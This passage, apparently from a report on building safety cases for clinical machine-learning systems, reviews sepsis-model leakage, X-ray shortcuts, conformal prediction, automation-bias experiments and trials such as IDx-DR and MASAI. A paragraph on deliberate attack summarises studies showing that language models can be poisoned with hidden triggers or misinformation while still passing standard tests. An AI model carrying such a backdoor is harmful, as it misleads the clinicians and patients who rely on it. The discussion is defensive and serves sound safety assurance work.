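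### Predictions that came after the doctors

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's performance depended heavily on which scores the researchers counted:

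| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff ordered any sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the drop looks like a result of the leakage described earlier. But an earlier cut-off also gives the model less information about each patient, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

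The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found worse performance where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUC for each hospital. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and each site had tens of thousands of encounters, so chance cannot explain the spread. The review's pooled estimate from all the outside studies was 0.65, which would overstate the model's performance at a hospital where the true figure is 0.54.

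### The revised model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). STAT's *Epic overhauls sepsis model amid scrutiny* (2022) reported that the company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use, and had changed its definition of sepsis onset. The new version combines many small decision trees. Its labels follow Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

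Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
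| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, but a threshold chosen at one hospital can work badly at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, perhaps because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to distinguish from a patient's other illnesses.

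The 60% sensitivity at Michigan also depends on which patients the researchers excluded. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unstable, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. If those patients count as missed, the sensitivity falls to about 42%.

Doctors at the four sites could see the alerts, which could have biased the test. Sepsis-3 identifies suspected infection partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A false alarm that prompted those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition, and the alarm would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the change of model, which is somewhat reassuring.

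A silent test, which hides the scores from staff, avoids this problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports one on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in Massachusetts, using a model trained on earlier patients there. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. The model and the patients were the same each time, so the choice of definition alone changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

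The mix of patients also inflated the model's AUC. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below the rest is easy and raises the overall AUC. However, counting only the scores from before staff ordered antibiotics or cultures did not reduce the AUC under Sepsis-3. Counting only those from before the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75, which is still much better than the original model's result.

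*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local training, also silently, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse using the software experiences.

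None of these three studies compared the model with and without local training at the same hospital, so they don't show how much local training helps. They do show that a useful claim would have to specify the hospital, the definition of sepsis, the alert threshold, how long before treatment the alert came, and how many alerts staff would have to handle. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

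### Shortcuts that look like skill

A model takes a shortcut when it gets the right answer from something that accompanies a disease in the training data instead of from signs of the disease itself. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee demonstrated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, many researchers took chest X-rays of patients with covid-19 from one collection and those of patients without it from another. A network could do well on such data by recognising which collection an image came from.

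DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in this way. The networks classified held-back images from the same collections almost perfectly, but were much less accurate on images from other hospitals. To find out why, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most influenced the output, and used another network to alter images until the classification changed. Both methods highlighted features outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders.

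Outside data exposed the problem because the shortcuts no longer worked there. DeGrave and colleagues warned that other shortcuts may work in many hospitals, and that a model could therefore pass an external validation without using signs of the disease. For example, doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so testing the Epic model at ten more hospitals would not have revealed the leak unless the testers also looked at the timing.

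### Altering the inputs step by step

Developers can also look for weaknesses by altering the test data. They might blur a set of retinal scans in five stages, or delete a blood result from complete patient records, delay it by an hour or add a realistic measurement error. They should report an error rate for each stage, because an average would hide the point at which the model starts to fail. If errors rose sharply only at the heaviest blur, for example, the clinic could set its image-quality check to reject scans that blurred.

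A test on altered inputs is useful only if the alterations resemble real faults and do not change the correct answer. Heavy blur, for example, can erase the signs of disease, so that even an expert could not read the scan. Real faults also occur together, and nobody can test every combination.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of a list of trials. The property proved is usually local robustness, which means that, for a particular input x and a limit ε, the model gives the same classification to every input x′ whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most ε.

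For a simple model, the proof takes one line. Suppose an alarm sounds when 0.04 × heart rate + 0.5 × lactate reaches 6. A patient with a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 2 scores 5. If the heart rate could be wrong by 5 and the lactate by 0.2, the score could rise by at most:

0.04 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

No measurement error within those limits can set off the alarm for this patient.

Robustness is much harder to prove for neural networks. Many of them contain units that either pass a number on or output zero, and an exact proof may have to cover every combination. Twenty units that could do either already give about a million combinations, and an image network can have millions of units. Faster methods calculate outer limits for each layer's output. If the limits are too wide, the result is inconclusive, even when the network is robust.

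The property is also a poor match for clinical risk. Limiting each pixel's change to a small ε covers faint noise, but shifting the scan slightly to one side changes many pixels by far more than ε and makes no difference to a doctor. Each proof covers only small changes to one input, so it does not apply to the next patient. Nor does it show that the classification was right, because a model can give the same wrong answer for all of those changes. Proofs are more useful for small models that work on patient records, where a developer can prove something clinicians care about, such as that a higher lactate level never lowers the sepsis score.

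### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can reject cases that differ too much from the training data. The simplest checks read the scanner's name or the file format. Others measure how far a new scan lies from the training scans, often using the network's internal features, and reject it if the distance exceeds a set limit.

The previous section assumed that the model fails on every scan from an unsupported machine, which gave an overall error bound of b × (1 − q) + q. If a detector catches a proportion c of those scans, the bound becomes:

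b × (1 − q) + q × (1 − c)

At the eye clinic, b was 1.2% and q was 1%. A detector that catches 90% of the unsupported scans reduces the bound from about 2.2% to about 1.3%, within the 2% limit. The developer then needs evidence for the 90% figure from kinds of scan not used to build the detector. The safety case must also cover patients whose scans the detector rejects, because someone still needs to read those scans.

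A case that resembles the training data can still be difficult. Some systems therefore abstain, passing the case to a clinician when no diagnosis has a high enough probability. Abstention lowers the error rate on the remaining cases, and a model could achieve a low rate by answering only the easy ones. Developers should therefore always report the error rate together with the share of cases passed to clinicians.

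### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to decide when a model should give more than one answer. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α and sets aside n patients with known diagnoses, called the calibration set. For each of them, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the system lists every answer whose own score is no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee is:

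P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the eye clinic has 19 calibration patients and chooses an α of 10%. Then k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the system lists every referral with a probability of at least 25%:

| | Urgent | Semi-urgent | Routine | Observation | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | Urgent |
| Patient B | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | Urgent, semi-urgent |

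If the new patient is interchangeable with the 19 others, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a bad model will produce long and unhelpful lists.

Patients are interchangeable, or "exchangeable", if shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new scanner or a different hospital can break this assumption, so the guarantee can fail just when staff most need a warning. Calibrating on the hospital's own recent patients can help.

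The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 10% are urgent, the 90% guarantee could hold even if the list were wrong for every urgent patient. A clinic that sends every patient with two or more answers on their list to a specialist has a similar problem. If half the patients get a single answer and all the errors fall among them, up to 20% of the single answers could be wrong.

The developer can calibrate on urgent patients alone. With an α of 2%, the method needs at least 49 of them. But the 2% is also an average over the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. With only 49 patients, the true error rate could be 6% or more about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that it is at most 2%, the clinic needs about 150 urgent patients, the same number the rule of three gives, so conformal prediction does not remove the need for a large test.

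### Deliberate attack

All of these methods deal with accidents. An attacker looks for the inputs on which a model fails, however rare they are, so a low error rate on ordinary patients is weak evidence of security. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause an error, often too slightly for a person to notice. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that a provider could profit by changing the output of a model that an insurer uses to approve payments.

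Developers can make a model harder to fool by adding adversarial examples to its training data. This mainly protects against the kinds of alteration they included, and an attacker may use a different kind.

Poisoning is an attack on the training data. The attacker might mislabel certain patients, or teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger and otherwise behave normally. Recent findings come mostly from language models. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The model produced more harmful medical text but did as well as an unpoisoned model on standard medical tests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a trigger in models of very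 different sizes, so a larger training set did not protect against the attack.

The same numbers may not apply to a sepsis score or a retinal scan. But the result on standard tests matters for any safety case, because it means that good test results are not evidence of clean training data. The developer needs separate claims that the training records came from known sources, that only authorised people could change them, and that the model installed in the hospital is the one the testers examined. The route by which scans and records reach the model needs a similar claim. A separate team can test these claims by trying to disprove them. A model retrained at each hospital, like Epic's, has a new training set each time, so the claims about its data need new evidence at every site.

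### Explanations as safety evidence

DeGrave and colleagues found the covid-19 shortcuts with methods that explain a network's output. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) tried using such explanations to argue for the safety of a model that advises on weaning intensive care patients from a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia.

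The model was a neural network that used 25 items from the patient's record to predict whether the patient would be ready within the next hour. Its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights a person can read. Jia and colleagues chose the network for its performance and used explanations to make up for its opacity. They put the results in a GSN safety argument, where explanations supported three of its claims.

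One claim concerned the choice of training data. The team was unsure whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. They then chose a test patient on whom the networks disagreed and estimated how far each training case had pushed the prediction towards or away from the correct answer. Three of the 15 cases that pushed it furthest away came from the group in question, and the team excluded the whole group. This is a reasonable use of the method, but it relies on one test patient. The safety requirement is also meant to protect the very patients who were excluded, so a reviewer would want to know how the final model performs on them.

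Another claim was that the model relied on clinically sensible information. The patient's level of sedation ranked first among the inputs, followed by the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians and published checklists supported this ranking. Age, sex and ethnicity had almost no influence.

This evidence would help to rule out absurd shortcuts but would not catch plausible ones. Doctors control the ventilator's mode and often reduce sedation when preparing to remove the tube. A model that relied on these inputs might be predicting what the doctors were about to do, as the first Epic model did with antibiotics, and the ranking would still look sensible. A low ranking for ethnicity does not prove that the model is fair either. The cost model that underestimated Black patients' needs, for example, did not use race at all.

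The third claim was robustness. Jia and colleagues searched for counterfactuals, which are small changes to a patient's record that would reverse the prediction. For one patient whom the model predicted should stay on the ventilator, at least five of the 25 items had to change. All three counterfactuals they found included a successfully completed breathing trial, a test that doctors use to judge whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator. They acknowledged that one patient cannot establish robustness and marked this part of the argument as unfinished.

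Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but cannot justify using a model on their own. Researchers have not agreed how to measure the quality of an explanation, so the explanation itself needs a confidence argument. Even a faithful account of how a model reaches its predictions does not show that patients do better when doctors follow them. Jia and colleagues expected clinical trials would often be needed as well.

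## Evidence from clinicians and patients: human oversight and trials

The ventilator model only gives advice, and a doctor decides when to remove the tube. Many safety cases rely on this arrangement to control the risk from a model's errors. The 2% limit for the eye clinic likewise assumes that clinicians overrule three out of four wrong "observation only" suggestions. Tests on recorded patients cannot support that assumption, because no clinician takes part in them.

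### Human oversight as a testable claim

The statement "a clinician makes the final decision" describes the care pathway but not how much risk the clinician removes. The claim that clinicians overrule at least 75% of the system's wrong suggestions during normal work is more useful because a reviewer can test it.

The percentage matters a great deal. A model with a 2% error rate makes 20 of these errors per 1,000 urgent patients:

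| Share of errors that clinicians catch | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 75% | 15 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |

The invented limit for the whole pathway was five. The clinic is well within it if clinicians catch 90% of the errors, but if they catch only half, five times as many patients are wrongly left waiting with the same model.

Clinicians can also overrule the model when it is right. If they sent just 0.5% of the other 980 urgent patients to observation, they would add about five errors, which alone would reach the limit. A test of oversight should therefore count the correct outputs that clinicians overrule as well as the model errors they miss.

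Suppose clinicians see 40 wrong suggestions and catch 36. The 95% upper bound on the share they miss is about 21%, so the result supports the claim that they catch at least 75%, if the 40 decisions are independent. But a model with a 2% error rate would make 40 such errors in about 2,000 urgent patients, so waiting for them could take years. Planting errors in live care would endanger patients, so developers usually plant them in a simulated test, where clinicians may be more alert than usual.

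The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. Clinicians and models often find the same scans difficult, so a clinician who catches 90% of obvious planted errors may catch far fewer of the model's own.

### Why catches may fall as the model improves

If a model has a 2% error rate, a clinician who reviews 20 of its suggestions a day, five of them for urgent patients, will encounter a dangerous error about once every ten working days. At 0.2%, this happens about once every 100 working days, or once in some 2,000 suggestions. By then the clinician has good reason to trust the model and little practice at correcting it. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

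A more accurate model can therefore leave patients no safer. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the share of errors clinicians catch falls from 75% to 50%, five errors per 1,000 still go uncaught. If clinicians catch only 40%, the number rises to six. A developer who updates a model needs new evidence about oversight as well as new test results.

Researchers have little direct evidence of how large this effect is in clinics, but rarity does seem to change how people read images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' results in a test with the results for the same 758 mammograms in ordinary screening. Half the mammograms in the test showed cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Without AI, sensitivity was 81% in the test and 61% in the original screening, while specificity was 67% and 98%. Radiologists were much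 more willing to suspect cancer when it was common. Other conditions may have differed too, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a catch rate from a test full of errors will hold in a clinic where errors are rare.

In the same test, AI support lowered the radiologists' sensitivity from 81% to 75%. With it, they found 16 cancers they had missed unaided, but missed 39 they had found unaided.

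Clinicians may also lose skills that they no longer practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres had introduced software that detects adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Without the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

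### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how clinicians respond to wrong advice. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating on a standard scale of suspicion in these shares of cases:

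| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group fell well short of the 75% the eye clinic needs. At their rate, about 11 of every 20 errors would get through. But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. A rating could also be wrong without changing the patient's care, and the radiologists knew no real patient depended on their answers.

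A model can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something, much as a wrong "observation only" suggestion does. Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the study included this comparison, it is better evidence that the AI itself made the readers less likely to find these cancers. But it was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

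The effect of experience varies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some with false AI warnings of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. For the scans with false warnings, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. A safety case that relies on oversight should therefore specify who provides it, because a hospital might give the job to junior staff.

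Language models can have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three cases.

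Doctors who received advice without planted errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average for the flawed-advice group includes some doctors who may never have seen the errors.

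This result undermines a safety case that offers training as its only protection against automation bias. The trial had no untrained group, however, so it does not show that training is useless. An experiment that Sánchez cites found that wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The problem may therefore have more to do with taking advice in general than with using AI.

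Simulated cases may not reflect real practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors did not simply copy its output, but it does not show how many of its errors they would catch.

A developer can try to improve oversight through design, for instance by asking clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the model's output. The developer would then need to measure whether clinicians catch more of the model's errors as a result.

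### From silent running to randomised trials

Developers can gather evidence about people in stages, with the risk to patients rising only as the evidence grows:

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model processes live data, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. | Whether live data reach the model correctly, and how many alarms staff would have to handle |
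| Reader study | Clinicians assess recorded cases with and without the model. | How the advice changes their decisions |
| Early live evaluation | A small group of staff uses the system with real patients under close supervision. | Problems with training, workload and communication |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients, clinicians or hospitals get the system. | Whether the system changes care or outcomes |

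*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch. The system ran silently for three months before its launch in November 2018. The team corrected mismatches in data formats and set the alarm threshold so that one nurse would receive no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. Senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a delay of 72 hours. They were told to contact the ward if a patient needed immediate action, since it would be wrong to let a patient deteriorate to avoid disturbing the test.

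Live use exposed a different problem, which no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed. The nurse monitoring the system phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurses. The team found that the messages had to go directly to the bedside nurse, and changed the procedure.

DECIDE-AI is a 2022 reporting guideline for early live evaluations. Researchers following it describe the users and their training, identify the version of the system, and report errors, malfunctions and how closely users followed the advice. For a safety case, the rate at which users followed advice is useful only if researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and clinicians follow it 98% of the time, the advice they rejected may include every error or none.

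The reporting guideline for randomised trials is CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the general CONSORT guideline. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the system's version, any analysis of its errors, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, what expertise users needed and how the output contributed to decisions. Like the guidelines for tests on recorded patients, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI set standards for reporting but no minimum level of performance.

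Randomisation is not always practical. At Duke, a small group of intensively trained nurses covered the whole emergency department and could have applied what they learned from Sepsis Watch to patients in a control group. Sendak and colleagues therefore compared care before and after the launch. Other changes over time can affect such a comparison. Before the launch, only 51% of sepsis patients had received three key tests and treatments within three hours, and the US government was moving towards publishing hospitals' results on a similar measure, which could have improved care without any software.

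### IDx-DR, a system that works without a clinician

A developer who removes the clinician doesn't need to estimate a catch rate, but the model then has to meet the safety limit alone. IDx-DR works this way. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without an expert checking the images, whether the disease is more than mild and the patient should therefore see a specialist.

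*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested such a system on 900 people with diabetes at ten US practices. The camera operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and OCT scans, which a specialist reading centre graded as the reference standard. An outside firm held the finished software so that the manufacturer, which funded the trial, could not alter it.

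The researchers set two kinds of threshold in advance. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a minimum value with statistical confidence. The target was the performance that they expected when they chose the number of patients:

| | Minimum to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

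The trial succeeded by this rule, and its data show that sensitivity is very probably above the lower threshold of 75%. However, the interval begins at 81.8%, so the data do not support a safety case claiming that sensitivity is at least 85%, the higher threshold.

The results also exclude 73 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no complete reference grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but its confidence interval stayed above 75%. For the other 33, ten of whom had the disease, the software reported that the images were too poor to use. These failures are safe only if the practice sends patients with unusable images to a specialist.

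An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to novice photographers and a stricter reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. This is a strong argument for testing a system where people will use it.

The software missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, but it detected all 16 who had the most advanced form. Early disease usually progresses slowly, so the next annual check may still detect it in a patient whom the system misses. Existing care also misses cases, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and ophthalmologists in three earlier studies had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

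Removing the clinician creates another hazard, because an eye specialist might notice diseases that the software was not built to find. The software did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. A patient could take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR based partly on this trial. IDx-DR was the first AI system the agency authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician. The trial had no control group and did not measure whether patients kept their sight. The argument that the system's accuracy would benefit patients therefore relied on earlier evidence that detecting and treating the disease early prevents blindness.

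### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each examination, depending on the AI's risk estimate, and the AI helped them find suspicious areas.

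Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of them are cancers that the radiologists missed. Sánchez gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial:

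| | AI support | Standard reading | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit was below the 20% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. At that limit, AI support would lead to about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

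The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. If detection had stayed at 5.0 and only interval cancers had fallen, sensitivity would have been about 76%.

With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Radiologists might have found many of the remaining extra cancers at the next screening without AI, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those women would have been a mistake. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging,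 but the researchers did not formally compare these counts.

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, so the trial supports a claim that the programme can save radiologists' time without unacceptably increasing interval cancers. The main advantage of testing the whole pathway is that this claim doesn't need a separate estimate of how many AI errors radiologists catch, because any automation bias among them had already affected the results.

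### The kidney-injury alert trial

An accurate alert can still fail to help patients. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that told clinicians that a patient's kidney function had suddenly worsened. The alert used a fixed rule about creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so it was not an ML component. It was almost always right by that rule, as only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to meet it, because of laboratory errors.

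The trial randomly assigned patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States to an alert group, whose clinicians saw the alert, or a usual-care group, whose clinicians did not. The alert changed some decisions. For example, clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group. But the alert produced no overall benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or suffered further kidney damage.

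The results differed between hospitals:

| | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately and grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the data, so they call the finding "hypothesis generating". It is still hard to dismiss, because the difference at the non-teaching hospitals was unlikely to be due to chance alone and shrank but remained after adjustment for how ill the patients were. In the two years before the trial, the death rate at those hospitals had also been 8.6%.

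The researchers examined extra fluids, drugs, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the burden of other alerts, but none explained the difference in deaths. The alert may have distracted staff from more important work or prompted unnecessary treatment. A hazard analysis that considered only false alarms and missed cases would have left out both possibilities.

The safety monitoring could also have missed harm at the two non-teaching hospitals. An outside board checked the results four times during the trial, but its analyses combined all six hospitals, and most patients were at the teaching hospitals.

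Other studies are more favourable. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in deaths, but patients with alerts were less likely to suffer further kidney damage. The evidence shows that a developer cannot assume accurate information is harmless, but it does not show that kidney alerts are generally dangerous.

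### What a trial leaves open

Even large trials can miss rare harms. About 53,000 women in the Swedish trial had AI support. If the system caused serious harm to one woman in 50,000, the researchers could expect about one case and would probably not recognise its cause. Small subgroups create the same difficulty. IDx-DR detected all 16 people with advanced disease, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 17%. Sánchez also points out that researchers usually choose trial sizes to detect benefits and seldom to detect harms.

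Software can change before a trial's results are published. In the Swedish trial, the last women joined in December 2022 and the final results appeared in January 2026. A hospital that buys a newer version than the one tested needs an argument that the changes do not affect the trial's result. A reviewer can start checking that argument from the version number, which trials should report under CONSORT-AI.

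Results also depend on where a study takes place. If Wilson and colleagues had studied only the four teaching hospitals, they would have seen no sign of harm. The Swedish trial tested one AI system in one national programme, against two human readers. In a programme with only one reader, AI support might bring a larger benefit or a greater risk, because no second radiologist would be there to catch a mistake. A developer should treat each difference between the study site and the new site as a possible defeater, a specific reason to doubt that the result applies at the new site.

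### Whether every system needs a trial

Wilson and colleagues argue that hospitals should not introduce even seemingly harmless alerts without robust evidence of safety and effectiveness. Their own experience supports this. The ethics committees let them enrol patients without consent because the alert appeared to carry minimal risk, an assumption the researchers later called incorrect. Reader studies and accuracy tests would not have revealed the deaths, because the patients' outcomes depended on what staff did after reading the alert.

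One argument against requiring a trial in every case is practical. Suppose the eye clinic wanted to show that a new model halves the number of urgent patients wrongly sent to observation, from five to 2.5 per 1,000 urgent patients. A trial would need about 9,400 urgent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a quarter of patients were urgent, it would have to enrol about 75,000 people. Few developers could do this once, let alone for every update, and patients would go without a useful system in the meantime.

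A trial may also add little when earlier research has already established the benefit of a correct diagnosis. IDx-DR is an example. Doctors already know how to treat the disease it detects, so an accuracy study in ordinary practices, with no control group, was a reasonable basis for its main claim.

The AI Clinician is at the other extreme. A randomised trial is hard to avoid because old records cannot show which doses are best for sepsis, and wrong advice could harm a patient within hours. Most decision support falls somewhere in between, and the need for a trial grows with the harm that wrong advice could do and the number of untested assumptions about how staff will respond. If a developer decides against a trial, the safety case should state which of those assumptions still lack direct evidence and how the hospital will limit the risk if they are wrong.

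## Keeping the argument true after a hospital installs the system

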